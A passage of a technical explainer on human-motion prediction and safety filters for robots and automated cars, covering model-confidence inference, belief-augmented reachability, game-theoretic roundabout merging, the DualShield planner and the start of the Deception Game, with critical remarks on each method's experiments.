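| Unmodelled spill: the person walks around coffee the robot doesn't know about | Safest when inferring β | Shortest when inferring β |
| Unmodelled goal: the person visits two known goals, then returns to a starting point that isn't on the list | Similar for all three | Shortest when inferring β, by several seconds |

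Inferring $\beta$ therefore saved time in both settings where the model was incomplete, but increased the distance from the person only in the setting with the spill. It made little difference when the model was complete. The researchers had expected the low-confidence quadcopter to be slower in that case, but it did about as well as the others.

In the spill setting, the low-confidence quadcopter also came closer to people than the one that inferred $\beta$, although it was supposed to be the cautious one. This might be because its predictions spread probability thinly, but Fisac and colleagues don't give a reason.

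The two fixed values are deliberately extreme. Without a fixed value in between, such as 1, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit a well-chosen constant would have achieved without updating $\beta$. The results are also only distances and times, with no collision rate to compare with the 1% threshold.

Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter, a palm-sized Crazyflie 2.0, around a person walking in the motion-capture room. In Bajcsy's account of the spill scenario, a quadcopter with low confidence veers far off its path when the person turns. With high confidence, it keeps predicting a straight walk and comes dangerously close to the person. A quadcopter that infers $\beta$ lowers its confidence as the person turns and makes a small correction.

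### A person who never reacts

The model assumes that the person does not react to the robot, so the robot alone is responsible for keeping its distance. This was necessarily true in the replayed walks. Fisac and colleagues consider the assumption plausible for small drones that try not to disturb anyone, and argue that if a person does make way, a collision only becomes less likely.

A person who steps aside for the robot leaves the direct route to their goal, so the robot's confidence falls and it predicts a wider range of movements. It may then become more cautious just as the person is trying to let it through. Assuming that people never cooperate is safer when they don't cooperate, but in a crowd it can contribute to the freezing that Trautman describes.

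### More people, and cars

In Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, the same idea handles several robots and people. Each robot predicts every person separately and combines the risks as if they were independent:

$$P(\text{hit anyone}) \approx 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - P(\text{hit person } i)\big)$$

If two people each present a 0.6% risk at the same moment, the combined risk is about 1.2%, which would exceed a 1% threshold. The robots plan in a fixed order of priority, and each avoids the paths of the robots before it. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of people and robots, as with the pairwise checks in RSS.

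People affect one another, but the method doesn't model these interactions and relies on $\beta$ to compensate. Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with two quadcopters and two volunteers whose routes made them walk around each other. As the volunteers did so, the predictions became less certain and the quadcopters kept further away. One quadcopter waited for a volunteer to pass.

In a larger simulation, five robots reached their goals among ten pedestrians in an area of 25 by 20 metres. Predicting two seconds of movement took about 0.15 seconds per person, so predicting all ten people's movements one after another would take 1.5 seconds. A person walking at 1 metre per second would cover 1.5 metres in that time.

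Model confidence can also be used to monitor predictors learned from data. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how road users will move. In one test, a car with right of way approaches a junction at 21 metres per second when a second car sets off too early. The cars around the second car stay behind the stop line, so the network predicts that it will stay there too.

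With model confidence, the approaching car detects the potential collision 47.8 metres before the stop line. Stopping within that distance takes braking of about 4.6 m/s², which an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. Without model confidence, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. This is a single scenario, but it shows the kind of error that $\beta$ can catch. The network's prediction was reasonable, but the other driver's first movement was enough to cast doubt on it. The roundabout case below applies $\beta$ to drivers who lead or follow.

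### Faster predictions in 2026

The early robots had to move slowly because their predictions took so long. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui et al., 2026) speeds up the predictions by sampling possible walks instead of calculating the probability of every position on a grid. For each sample, or particle, the program draws a goal and a value of $\beta$ from the current belief, then draws each step from the noisily rational model. A graphics processor moves 8,192 particles in parallel, and the share that lands in each part of the room gives the probability that the person will be there.

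Predicting one person's movement ten time steps ahead takes 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The same particle method takes 2.49 seconds in plain Python on an ordinary processor, and the paper bases its headline 300-fold speed-up on this comparison. Compiled code on the ordinary processor takes 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor is about 29 times faster than efficient code.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, where people walked between goals that the robot had to infer. With five people and 21 possible goals, the robot updated its predictions 11 times per second and drove at 0.7 metres per second on average. With two people, eight goals and a faster-reacting planner, it made 45 predictions per second and reached 1.1 metres per second.

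The safety margins were looser than in 2018. The planner heavily penalised a position once the collision probability reached 10%, instead of rejecting it at 1%. The robot had no worst-case box around its planned position. When the slower of the two planners could not find a collision-free path in time, the robot kept following its previous one.

Freezing also returned when several people were in the room, because the predictions covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues responded by removing fast movements from the model of anyone the camera detected standing still. In effect, this shrinks the control bound for that person, which carries the same danger as ignoring the pedestrian who has just stood still at the kerb.

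These tests included some near-misses. Lu and colleagues attribute them to errors in tracking people's positions and to mismatches between the model and reality, and suggest adding FaSTrack's error bounds to strengthen the safety guarantees. They also saw that people often changed their movements in response to the robot, which the model assumes they never do.

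## A walker with two possible goals: belief as part of the state

The quadcopter updated its belief after every observation, but each forecast used only the current belief and ignored how that belief would change as the person kept walking. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) made the belief part of the state, so its predictions cover both where a person could be in a few seconds and what the robot would believe about them by then.

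In their example, a person crosses a room at a fixed speed and chooses only which way to head. The robot knows of two places the person might be going. In its model, the person's heading is normally distributed around the direction of their goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The joint state has three coordinates:

$$z = (h_x,\ h_y,\ b)$$

The first two coordinates give the person's position, and $b$ is the probability that they are walking to goal 1. The probability of goal 2 is $1-b$, so it doesn't need a separate coordinate.

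### How one step moves position and belief

Suppose goal 1 is 45 degrees to the walker's left, goal 2 is 45 degrees to the right, and $b$ is 0.5. A step toward goal 1 changes the walker's position and is also evidence about their goal. In the model, that heading has a probability density of 0.51 per radian if the walker wants goal 1 and 0.07 if they want goal 2, so Bayes' rule raises $b$ to 0.88. A second such step raises it to 0.98. If the first step were straight ahead instead, it would be equally likely under both goals, so the walker's position would change but $b$ would stay at 0.5.

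The reachability solver works in continuous time, so Bansal and colleagues replace these jumps with a rate of change:

$$\dot b = \gamma\,(b^{+} - b) + k(b)$$

Here $b^{+}$ is the value Bayes' rule would give after the current movement, and $\gamma$ is the number of observations per second. With ten observations per second, if the walker heads for goal 1, $b$ rises from 0.5 to about 0.54 in the first hundredth of a second. The term $k(b)$ accounts for people changing their goals, and is zero if the goal is fixed.

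### The threshold δ

A full probabilistic forecast weighs every sequence of steps by its probability. Bansal and colleagues use the probabilities only to sort headings into two groups. At each joint state, the walker may take any heading $u$ in the set

$$U(z) = \{\,u : b\,p(u \mid x; g_1) + (1-b)\,p(u \mid x; g_2) \ge \delta \,\}$$

where $x$ is the walker's position and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two goals. The prediction treats all the headings in this set as possible and drops the rest. In other words, $U(z)$ is a control bound that depends on the belief, and it changes during the prediction as the belief does.

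For the walker above, these are the densities that the solver compares with $\delta$ (ignoring the small change in angles as the person moves):

| Belief in goal 1 | Toward goal 1 | Straight ahead | Toward goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, at the start | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.88, after one step toward goal 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.98, after two steps toward goal 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

If $\delta$ is 0.1, the walker can take one step toward goal 1 and then turn toward goal 2, but after two steps the prediction rules out that turn. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the prediction rules it out after one step. If $\delta$ is 0.02, the turn always remains possible. At this value, even a robot that is certain of goal 1 excludes only headings more than about 115 degrees from the direction of that goal.

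Bajcsy explains why the belief has to change within the prediction. A simpler method would use the starting belief to compute the allowed headings at every step, but this would model a person who picks a new goal at random each time. The top row of the table would always apply, so zigzagging between the two goals would count as plausible throughout.

The solver collects every combination of position and belief that the walker can reach through allowed headings. Bansal and colleagues call this the *belief-augmented forward reachable set*. It extends forward in time from where the person is now, whereas a safe set is computed backward from the failures. To plan a path, the robot drops the belief coordinate and treats the remaining region of floor at each future moment as a solid obstacle.

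When $\delta$ is zero, the region is the full worst-case set. For someone walking at 0.6 metres per second, that is a disc with a radius of 1.2 metres after two seconds. As $\delta$ rises, the region shrinks toward the area that is likely under a probabilistic forecast. Bansal and colleagues warn that setting $\delta$ too high makes the prediction overly optimistic.

A fixed $\delta$ can fail, as the quadcopter's 1% limit can, when the model spreads its probability thinly. If every direction is equally likely, each heading has a density of 0.16 per radian, so a threshold of 0.2 would exclude all of them. This problem matters for Bajcsy's suggestion that future work combine the method with model confidence.

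### Straight between the goals

In the main test, a person walks straight toward a third place, midway between the two goals, that the robot doesn't know about. A standard Bayesian forecast handles this badly because it multiplies probabilities over many steps. In the example above, under either goal, a step straight ahead is 61% as likely as a step directly toward that goal. Over 18 steps, the straight path becomes about 8,000 times less likely than the direct one. The forecast therefore concentrates on two branches, one toward each goal, and the robot treats the gap between them as free, even though the person is walking there.

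The threshold method checks each step separately, so the number of steps already taken straight ahead does not matter. Walking straight ahead has a density of 0.31, which passes a threshold of 0.2. Bansal and colleagues found that their set contained the floor straight ahead at $\delta = 0.2$. But the angle between straight ahead and each goal widens as the person approaches the line between the goals, and the density would fall below 0.2 once that angle exceeded about 61 degrees. With a threshold of 0.02, the straight path remains in the set up to that line.

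In simulation, a robot that used the Bayesian forecast collided with the walker, while one that used the belief-augmented set went around them. The researchers repeated the test with a person and a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, while a motion-capture system measured the person's position 200 times per second. Bajcsy describes what happened with each kind of prediction:

- With the full worst-case set, the robot made such a wide detour that it left the test area.
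- With the Bayesian forecast, it collided with the person.
- With the belief-augmented set, it corrected its course early and reached its goal.

These demonstrations covered one situation, chosen because the Bayesian model was wrong about it, so they do not show how often each method fails.

Bansal and colleagues also give a condition under which the prediction is reliable even if the robot's probabilities are wrong. The condition is that every heading with a density of at least $\delta$ under the person's true intention also has a density of at least $\delta$ under the robot's belief. The predicted set then contains every position the person can reach through such headings. The robot doesn't need to know how likely each heading is, only which headings are likely enough. But the condition can fail if the robot is confident in the wrong goal. If its belief in goal 1 is 0.98 and $\delta$ is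 0.2, a person who is really walking to goal 2 will immediately take a heading that the prediction excludes.

### How much floor the prediction covers

Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested the method on more kinds of unexpected behaviour in *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction*, which is also part of Bajcsy's thesis. They simulated people walking to a known goal at five levels of randomness, with seven starting points for each level. They also simulated walks to seven unknown goals and walks around seven obstacles that the robot didn't know about. They counted a prediction as accurate if it contained the person's true path over the whole prediction horizon.

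In the tests with varying randomness and $\delta = 0.02$, the belief-augmented set covered about 45% of the full worst-case set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian forecast covered. The belief-augmented set remained accurate at every level of randomness. In the other two tests, the Bayesian forecast became less accurate as people departed further from the model, while the belief-augmented set stayed more accurate. In one run, a person heading for goal 2 stepped around an obstacle, and the robot's belief in goal 1 rose sharply. The Bayesian forecast shifted toward the wrong goal, but the belief-augmented set still contained the person's path.

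Some of this advantage may come from covering more floor. A Bayesian forecast with a lower cut-off would also cover more floor and miss less often, and the experiments don't compare the two methods using forecasts of equal size.

### What the prediction costs to compute

Bansal and colleagues say that their method needs much less computation than a full probabilistic prediction, but they don't report running times. Bajcsy explains that when people can change goals as they walk, the Bayesian predictor in the comparison considers every possible sequence of goals. With two goals and 11 time steps, there are 2,048 sequences, and the researchers found predictions beyond 1.8 seconds impractical. The computation needed for the belief-augmented set grows only in proportion to the length of the prediction.

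The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because a Bayesian predictor does not have to list the sequences. In the researchers' model, the person's next goal depends only on the current one, so a program could store the joint probability of each position and goal and update it at every step. The computation required would then also grow in proportion to the length of the prediction.

The number of goals limits the belief-augmented set more severely, because each goal after the first adds a coordinate to the state. With five goals, the problem has six dimensions, which is around the practical limit for exact computation. Lu and colleagues' particle method handled 21 goals on a wheeled robot, but it produces sampled probabilities instead of a reachable set.

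### How long it takes to learn the truth

The same joint state can show how long a robot will take to work out what somebody is doing. The designer assumes that one hypothesis is true and allows only actions that are likely enough under it. The solver then finds the earliest and latest times at which the robot's belief in that hypothesis could reach a target, such as 0.9. In discrete time, this amounts to

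$$T_{\text{best}}(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b \ge 0.9 \\ \Delta t + \min_{u}\, T_{\text{best}}\big(f(z,u)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is now the belief in the assumed hypothesis, $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $f$ gives the next position and belief. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the worst case, in which the person behaves as ambiguously as the threshold allows.

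Bansal and colleagues apply this to a robot that assigns a 90% probability to a person wandering at random, when the person is actually walking straight with a slight wobble. The robot corrects its belief in 3.2 seconds at best, if the person walks perfectly straight, and in 11.2 seconds at worst, if they keep veering 15 degrees off course. A robot designed to be safe under both hypotheses has to guard against both for those 11.2 seconds.

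Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, extend this to other learning algorithms. They treat the algorithm as a dynamical system whose state is the robot's current estimate and whose control input is the observed human behaviour. They tried the idea at a road junction, in a bookshop, in a living room and on a robot that learns preferences by gradient descent.

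At the junction, an automated car needs to turn left while an oncoming human driver may go straight or turn left. The automated car uses a contingency plan: it guards against both possibilities until a branching time, then commits to the plan for whichever looks right. If it branches before it has enough information, it may commit to the wrong plan.

Bajcsy and colleagues set the branching time to the worst-case time for reaching 90% confidence in the driver's true intention, using the slower of the two possibilities. They compared this with a car that never stopped guarding against both, and with one that branched after 0.33 seconds. At about 11 observations per second, the early-branching car had seen only three or four. The trials varied both cars' initial speeds, the driver's goal and the robot's starting belief:

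| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to goal | Closest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches at worst-case learning time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |
| | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

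A negative gap means a collision. The car that branched early had a negative average gap unless its initial belief was correct. The car that waited for the computed time kept a similar gap regardless of its initial belief, and got closer to its goal than the car that never branched.

These gaps are averages. For the car that waited, their standard deviations were 0.77 to 0.88 metres, larger than the averages, so some trials may still have ended in collisions. Bajcsy and colleagues chose 0.33 seconds to illustrate an uninformed choice, and they did not test whether a longer fixed delay would have worked as well. Their worst case also leaves out unusual driving, because the model has only three steering actions and the analysis ignores any with a probability below 0.27. Inferring the intent of a less typical driver could therefore take longer.

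In the bookshop, the robot expects a person to walk to the door and, like the quadcopter, estimates its confidence in its model. Starting from even odds, it needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds in the best case to become 90% sure that the model is wrong, depending on where the person starts. Somebody walking at 0.6 metres per second would cover at least 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time. Detection is slowest in a cramped corner, where every available step could be part of a route to the door. The argument for the quadcopter's planner was that it would notice a change of behaviour and replan, and this analysis gives the minimum time it would take to notice.

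In the living room, the researchers extracted the walks that produce the fastest and slowest learning of the person's goal. A person who wants to reveal their goal quickly will turn toward it at once, even if this isn't the most direct route, while one who wants to hide it will zigzag.

The last setting concerns how strongly a person prefers avoiding obstacles to taking a direct route. If the robot initially believes that the person mostly cares about avoiding obstacles (a weight of 0.9), it needs about 4.7 seconds to learn that they mostly care about reaching their goal. If it starts with a weight of 0.25, it can learn any other preference in under 2.2 seconds. The first case takes longer because shelves block the direct path, so even a person in a hurry has to walk around them and looks cautious at first.

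### The robot's own part

Only the person moves in all these computations, because the joint state leaves out the robot's position, speed and brakes. Bansal and colleagues deliberately separated prediction from planning, since a joint computation would be more demanding. The reachable set therefore shows where the person might be, and the learning time shows when the robot will no longer be uncertain about the person's goal, but neither shows whether the robot can still avoid a collision at that point. For example, the car that held its speed past the kerb detected the pedestrian setting off only when it could no longer stop.

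In the model, the person's behaviour also doesn't depend on the robot's. The person would act the same way whether or not a car edged forward to see if they would wait, so the model assigns no value to what the car learns by doing so. The belief-space filters that Hu describes, covered in a later case, include the robot's actions in the game.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) also includes the robot's control, but for uncertainty about physical states instead of intentions. Bansal and colleagues assume that the robot can measure everybody's position accurately, whereas Paudel and Borquez make the robot's estimate and its uncertainty part of the state, and treat unexpected sensor readings as moves by an adversary. In one of their examples, a car estimates its position from a beacon whose signal gets noisier with distance, so where the car drives affects how much it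 knows. The estimate of its two position coordinates and heading takes three numbers, and the uncertainty takes six more. Nine dimensions are too many for a grid, so they train a neural network to approximate the value function. Their probability guarantee applies to each moment separately and does not bound the risk over a whole trip.

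## A roundabout merge: who leads and who follows

Drivers respond to each other, an effect the pedestrian models above leave out. When a car edges into a roundabout, an approaching driver may slow down to make room. A worst-case filter can't assume the driver will do so, so it often aborts merges that would have gone smoothly. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, describe a filter that infers whether the other driver is likely to give way and, if so, guards against fewer of that driver's possible actions.

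### Two games

The filter combines two games. One is the *zero-sum* safety game from the first section. Any margin the robot car loses counts as the other driver's gain, so the analysis treats that driver as someone who wants a crash. The other is *general-sum*, meaning both drivers have their own goals, which can partly agree. Here the human driver wants to reach the speed limit, drive smoothly, keep to the lane, make progress and avoid a collision. Tian and colleagues learned the weight of each goal from recorded human driving.

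The general-sum game predicts which actions the driver might plausibly take. The zero-sum game then determines which states are safe even if the driver takes the worst of those actions.

The general-sum game is a *Stackelberg game*, a model that economists first used for markets with only a few sellers. One player, the leader, chooses a course of action while anticipating how the other will respond. The follower takes the leader's choice as given and picks the best reply. Suppose the driver at the roundabout has these rewards (the numbers are only for illustration):

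| | Robot car merges | Robot car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver keeps speed | −10 | 0 |
| Driver slows down | −1 | −1 |

The robot car's best choice is to merge if the driver slows down and to wait if the driver doesn't. If the driver is the follower and the car is merging, the driver's penalty is 1 for slowing down and 10 for keeping speed, so the driver slows down. If the driver is the leader, they expect the car to adapt. They keep speed because the car will then wait and they will incur no penalty.

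Drivers usually have no way to agree on who leads. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (2020) gives an example in which two drivers crash because each believes they are the leader. One changes lanes, expecting the other to give way, while the other drives on, expecting the first car to stay in its lane.

### From recent movements to a control bound

At each time step, the robot car solves the general-sum game once for each role the driver might have. The predictions use the noisily rational model from the quadcopter case, with the driver's total reward $R_H$ in place of $Q$:

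$$P(u_H \mid \text{follow},\beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\,u_H,\,u_R)}, \qquad P(u_H \mid \text{lead},\beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\,u_H,\,u_R^*(u_H))}$$

Here $u_H$ is the driver's sequence of accelerations and turning rates over the next two seconds, and $u_R$ is the robot car's planned control sequence. A leader's reward instead depends on $u_R^*(u_H)$, the robot car's best reply to the driver. The program compares a finite sample of possible driver trajectories because it can't check them all.

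The hidden state consists of the driver's role and the model confidence $\beta$, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. In the example, these are the probabilities that the driver keeps speed while the robot car merges:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.29 | 0.0001 | Almost 0 |
| Leader | 0.52 | 0.73 | Almost 1 |

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each of the six combinations of role and $\beta$, using both cars' recent movements. If the combinations start out equally likely and the driver slows down once, the probability that they are a follower rises from 50% to 78%.

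The filter then averages the six predictions, weighted by the belief, and drops every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less. In the example, after the driver has slowed down once, there is still a 19% chance that they will keep their speed next time. The filter would drop that possibility only after the driver had slowed down in 15 observations in a row.

The filter sets the control bound to the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate that occur at any moment in the remaining trajectories. For example, if the driver brakes or holds speed in every remaining trajectory, the filter stops guarding against acceleration. Tian and colleagues note that this step adds some caution, because the safety game lets the driver use any control within these limits at any time.

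The last step is to find the unsafe set, which contains the states where $V$ is below zero under this bound. The state already has five coordinates: the other car's relative position (two numbers), its relative heading and both cars' speeds. This is about as many as exact computation can handle, so Tian and colleagues leave the belief out of the state. They compute unsafe sets for various control bounds in advance, and the robot car looks up the set for the current bound. When the robot car reaches the edge of that set, the safe action overrides the planner.

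Related methods handle a changing bound in other ways. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) infers a driver's willingness to negotiate and combines precomputed unsafe sets until they cover a chosen share of the probability. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) adds the changing quantities to the state, so one computation covers a range of values. Doing this for all four numbers in the roundabout's control bound would make the problem nine-dimensional.

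### Why low confidence restores the worst case

A distracted driver who reacts to nobody will eventually do something that fits neither role. As in the quadcopter case, this shifts the belief toward low confidence, here a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both roles. The sampled trajectories then have similar probabilities. If those probabilities all stay above the threshold, the control bound widens to cover every sampled trajectory, and the unsafe set grows toward the worst-case one.

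This works only if the sample is small enough. Bajcsy points out that the threshold should be below one divided by the number of trajectories. With 500 equally likely trajectories, each has a probability of 0.002 and the filter keeps them all, but with 2,000, each has a probability of 0.0005 and the filter would drop them all. The restored set also contains only sampled trajectories, so if none includes the hardest swerve the other car can make, the filter won't guard against that swerve even when confidence is low.

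### Simulated merges and lane changes

Tian and colleagues simulated merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway, with three types of human driver. Modelled drivers play the Stackelberg game rationally, noisy drivers play it imperfectly, and distracted drivers hold their controls constant. The robot car's planner always assumes the human will follow, so the filter has to correct the plan when the human leads.

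Each row below averages 20 interactions. The override figures show how often the filter took control, and the last column shows how much the robot car's reward improved when it inferred the driver's role:

| Setting | Driver | Overrides, worst-case filter | Overrides, role-inferring filter | Reward improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
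| | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

(The paper defines overrides as a number of time steps but discusses them as percentages. The relative differences are the same either way.)

At the roundabout, the role-inferring filter took control 80% less often than the worst-case filter when the drivers were modelled. With distracted drivers, it took control almost as often as the worst-case filter, which suggests it detected that they didn't fit its model. There were no collisions with either filter. But 20 interactions without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%, and the modelled drivers behaved as the role-inferring filter's model predicted.

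Two further tests removed parts of the method. Without $\beta$, the filter relied entirely on the game, and the robot car collided in 25% of its roundabout interactions with distracted drivers. The filter's control bound did not account for those drivers' actual behavior, so the filter took control far less often, with an override figure of 11.3 instead of 41.7.

The other test kept $\beta$ but replaced the game with a model of drivers who ignore the robot, as in the quadcopter case. The robot car had no collisions with modelled drivers at the roundabout, but its override figure was 24.7, slightly above the worst-case filter's. The car's confidence stayed low when drivers responded to it, as the quadcopter's does when people step aside.

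### Recorded traffic

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of human-driven cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. At each time step, they compared the filter's unsafe set with a smaller one computed in hindsight, which guarded only against the range of controls the other driver actually used over the next two seconds. They measured excess caution as

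$$\frac{\text{area of the filter's unsafe set} - \text{area of the hindsight set}}{\text{area of the hindsight set}}$$

A set with twice the area of the hindsight set would score 100%. On average, the role-inferring filter's sets were much smaller than the worst-case sets but larger than the hindsight sets. The filter also flagged fewer interactions as unsafe than the worst-case filter did.

Tian and colleagues interpret the remaining excess area as a sign that the filter is still protective enough. But a larger set doesn't necessarily contain the smaller one, and the filter's set could have been too small at some moments even if it was larger on average. A replay also can't show whether an intervention would have prevented a crash, because the recorded drivers can't react to it.

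Real drivers sometimes entered even the hindsight unsafe sets. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how they construct the control bound and to the zero-sum game. Even when the analysis is given the range of controls a driver will use, the game models the driver as using them to cause a crash.

### When a yielding driver speeds up

The main weakness is that each unsafe set is computed as if the control bound will never change, a simplification that Hu and colleagues criticise in this and other methods. This can make the filter too cautious, because it doesn't account for what the driver's next movements may reveal about their role, or too lax, because the driver may stop yielding.

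Suppose the filter has inferred that an approaching driver won't accelerate. The driver is 12 metres from the merge point and travelling at 6 metres per second, so they will take at least 2 seconds to arrive. The robot car needs 1.8 seconds to clear that point, so the filter lets it merge. If the driver then accelerates at 3 m/s², they arrive in under 1.5 seconds, while the robot car is still in the way.

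The filter can detect the change quickly. In the earlier example, if a driver slows down 15 times and then keeps speed once, the estimated chance that they will keep speed again rises from under 0.1% to 27%, and the wider bound returns. But as with the pedestrian who stood still and then set off, the robot car may already be outside the smaller safe set. The proof that a car never leaves its safe set holds only if the control bound doesn't widen.

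A driver may also speed up because of what the robot car does. The filter predicts how the driver will respond to the robot car's planned path, but it may then make the robot car abandon that path for safety. If the robot car brakes halfway through a merge, a driver who was slowing down to let it in may decide to go first. The control bound doesn't account for this, since it came from predictions in which the robot car completed the merge.

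Even a driver who keeps the same role can depart from the predicted trajectory. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) study Stackelberg games in which the leader's belief about the follower changes partway through. They explain that if both players commit to full plans at the start, as in the predictions above, the leader's plan is generally no longer the best one later in the game. For example, a driver might keep speed to make the robot car wait, then slow down once it has stopped. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also prove that a leader with a wrong belief about the follower can sometimes do better than one with a correct belief.

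### DualShield: worst-case safety inside the planner

Tian and colleagues suggested that future planners should take the safety filter into account. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DualShield*, do this for a car making a U-turn across oncoming traffic. Their planner uses diffusion, which starts with random sequences of controls and gradually refines them into a good plan. It uses the safety value function to steer this process, by adding a penalty to the cost of each candidate plan:

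$$J = J_{\text{performance}} + 10 \sum_k \max(-V_k,\ 0)$$

Here $V_k$ is the lowest safety value across nearby cars at step $k$ of the plan. The penalty is zero while the plan stays in the safe set and grows as the plan moves further outside it. A filter then uses the same value function to make the smallest change to the chosen action that stops $V$ from falling too quickly, rather than switching to a fallback.

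DualShield keeps the zero-sum game between pairs of cars, the five relative coordinates and the precomputation, but drops the driver's role, model confidence and the changing control bound. Its grid has about 41 million points and took three hours to compute. The planner predicts that other cars will hold their velocity, and relies on the value function to handle cases where they don't.

Yang and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials at quarter scale with two oncoming cars. Each car might yield, ignore the robot car or accelerate to block it. They compared DualShield with three other planners:

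| Planner | Completed the U-turn | Collided | Average completion time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with a distance penalty | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 0.41 s |
| Conventional optimisation | 0% | 0% | None completed | 0.38 s |
| DualGuard-MPPI | 80% | 0% | 7.39 s | 0.24 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 0.78 s |

DualGuard-MPPI also uses a reachability value function in both planning and filtering, but it searches through random variations of its current plan. The comparison may understate its performance, because Yang and colleagues say their version of it rejects unsafe samples, whereas Borquez, Raus and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard MPPI*, correct unsafe samples so that all of them contribute to the plan.

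DualShield's results suggest that a car can guard against uncooperative drivers without freezing if its planner accounts for the safety filter. But DualShield's guarantee depends on fixed limits on how other cars move, as in RSS. The analysis assumes that other cars turn at no more than 10 degrees per second, although the robot car can turn at 60. The blocking cars accelerated at the highest rate the analysis allows, so the trials didn't test what happens when a driver exceeds the limits.

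The value function also covers only the next second, and the filter may relax its safety constraint, at a high penalty, when no action satisfies it. The trials didn't include a filter that infers roles, so they can't show whether inferring them would make the U-turn faster or safer. As tested, DualShield is too slow to run live, since it takes 0.78 seconds to plan each 0.1-second step.

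## A car and a deceptive pedestrian: a game over motion and belief

The Deception Game, by Hu and colleagues, puts both agents' motion and the robot's belief into one state, whereas the roundabout filter leaves out the belief and the prediction method for the walker with two goals leaves out the robot. The game's safety value function therefore accounts for what the robot will learn during the encounter and whether it will learn it in time. The game is named for its worst-case opponent, a person who moves ambiguously on purpose.

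The paper's main example is the simulated road crossing from the first section, where the car doesn't know whether the person is walking or riding a Segway. The car has to get past without hitting the person or leaving the road. Pedestrians and riders both move along the road at up to 0.75 metres per second. Across the road, a pedestrian's velocity is between −2 and 2 metres per second and a rider's is between −8 and 0, where negative values mean moving down on a map of the road. A rider can therefore cross faster than a pedestrian but can't turn back.

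### A control bound that follows the belief

The state of the game is $z = (x, b)$, the physical state together with the belief. The car guards against the actions in this set:

$$\hat H(z) = \bigcup_{\theta\,:\; b(\theta)\,\ge\,\epsilon} H_\theta(x)$$

Here $H_\theta$ contains the actions open to a person of type $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold the designer chooses. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the car guards against every speed from −8 to 2 as long as both types have a probability of at least 0.2. If the Segway's probability falls below 0.2, the car guards only against speeds from −2 to 2. If the pedestrian's probability falls below 0.2, it guards only against speeds from −8 to 0.

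Bayes' rule updates the belief. The car's model of each type is a normal distribution centred on the middle of that type's range, which is 0 for a pedestrian and −4 for a rider. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 metres per second and the car makes one observation per second. Starting from even odds, one second of movement has these effects:

| Person's speed (m/s) | New probability of "pedestrian" | Speeds the car guards against next |
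|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | −2 to 2 |
| 0 | 0.88 | −2 to 2 |
| −2 | 0.50 | −8 to 2 |
| −4 | 0.12 | −8 to 0 |
| −8 | 0.002 | −8 to 0 |

A speed of −2 is halfway between the two centres, so it fits both types equally well and doesn't help the car tell which type the pedestrian is. It is also a pedestrian's top speed in that direction.

The right threshold depends on the number of hypotheses. If nine possible goals are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.11, so a threshold of 0.2 would exclude them all and the car would guard against none of them. In one example, Hu and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.05 to nine goals.

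### The inference hypothesis

The guarantee depends on an assumption that Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*. At every moment, the person's next action must fit at least one type to which the car already gives the threshold probability. In symbols, $h_t \in \hat H(z_t)$ for all $t$.

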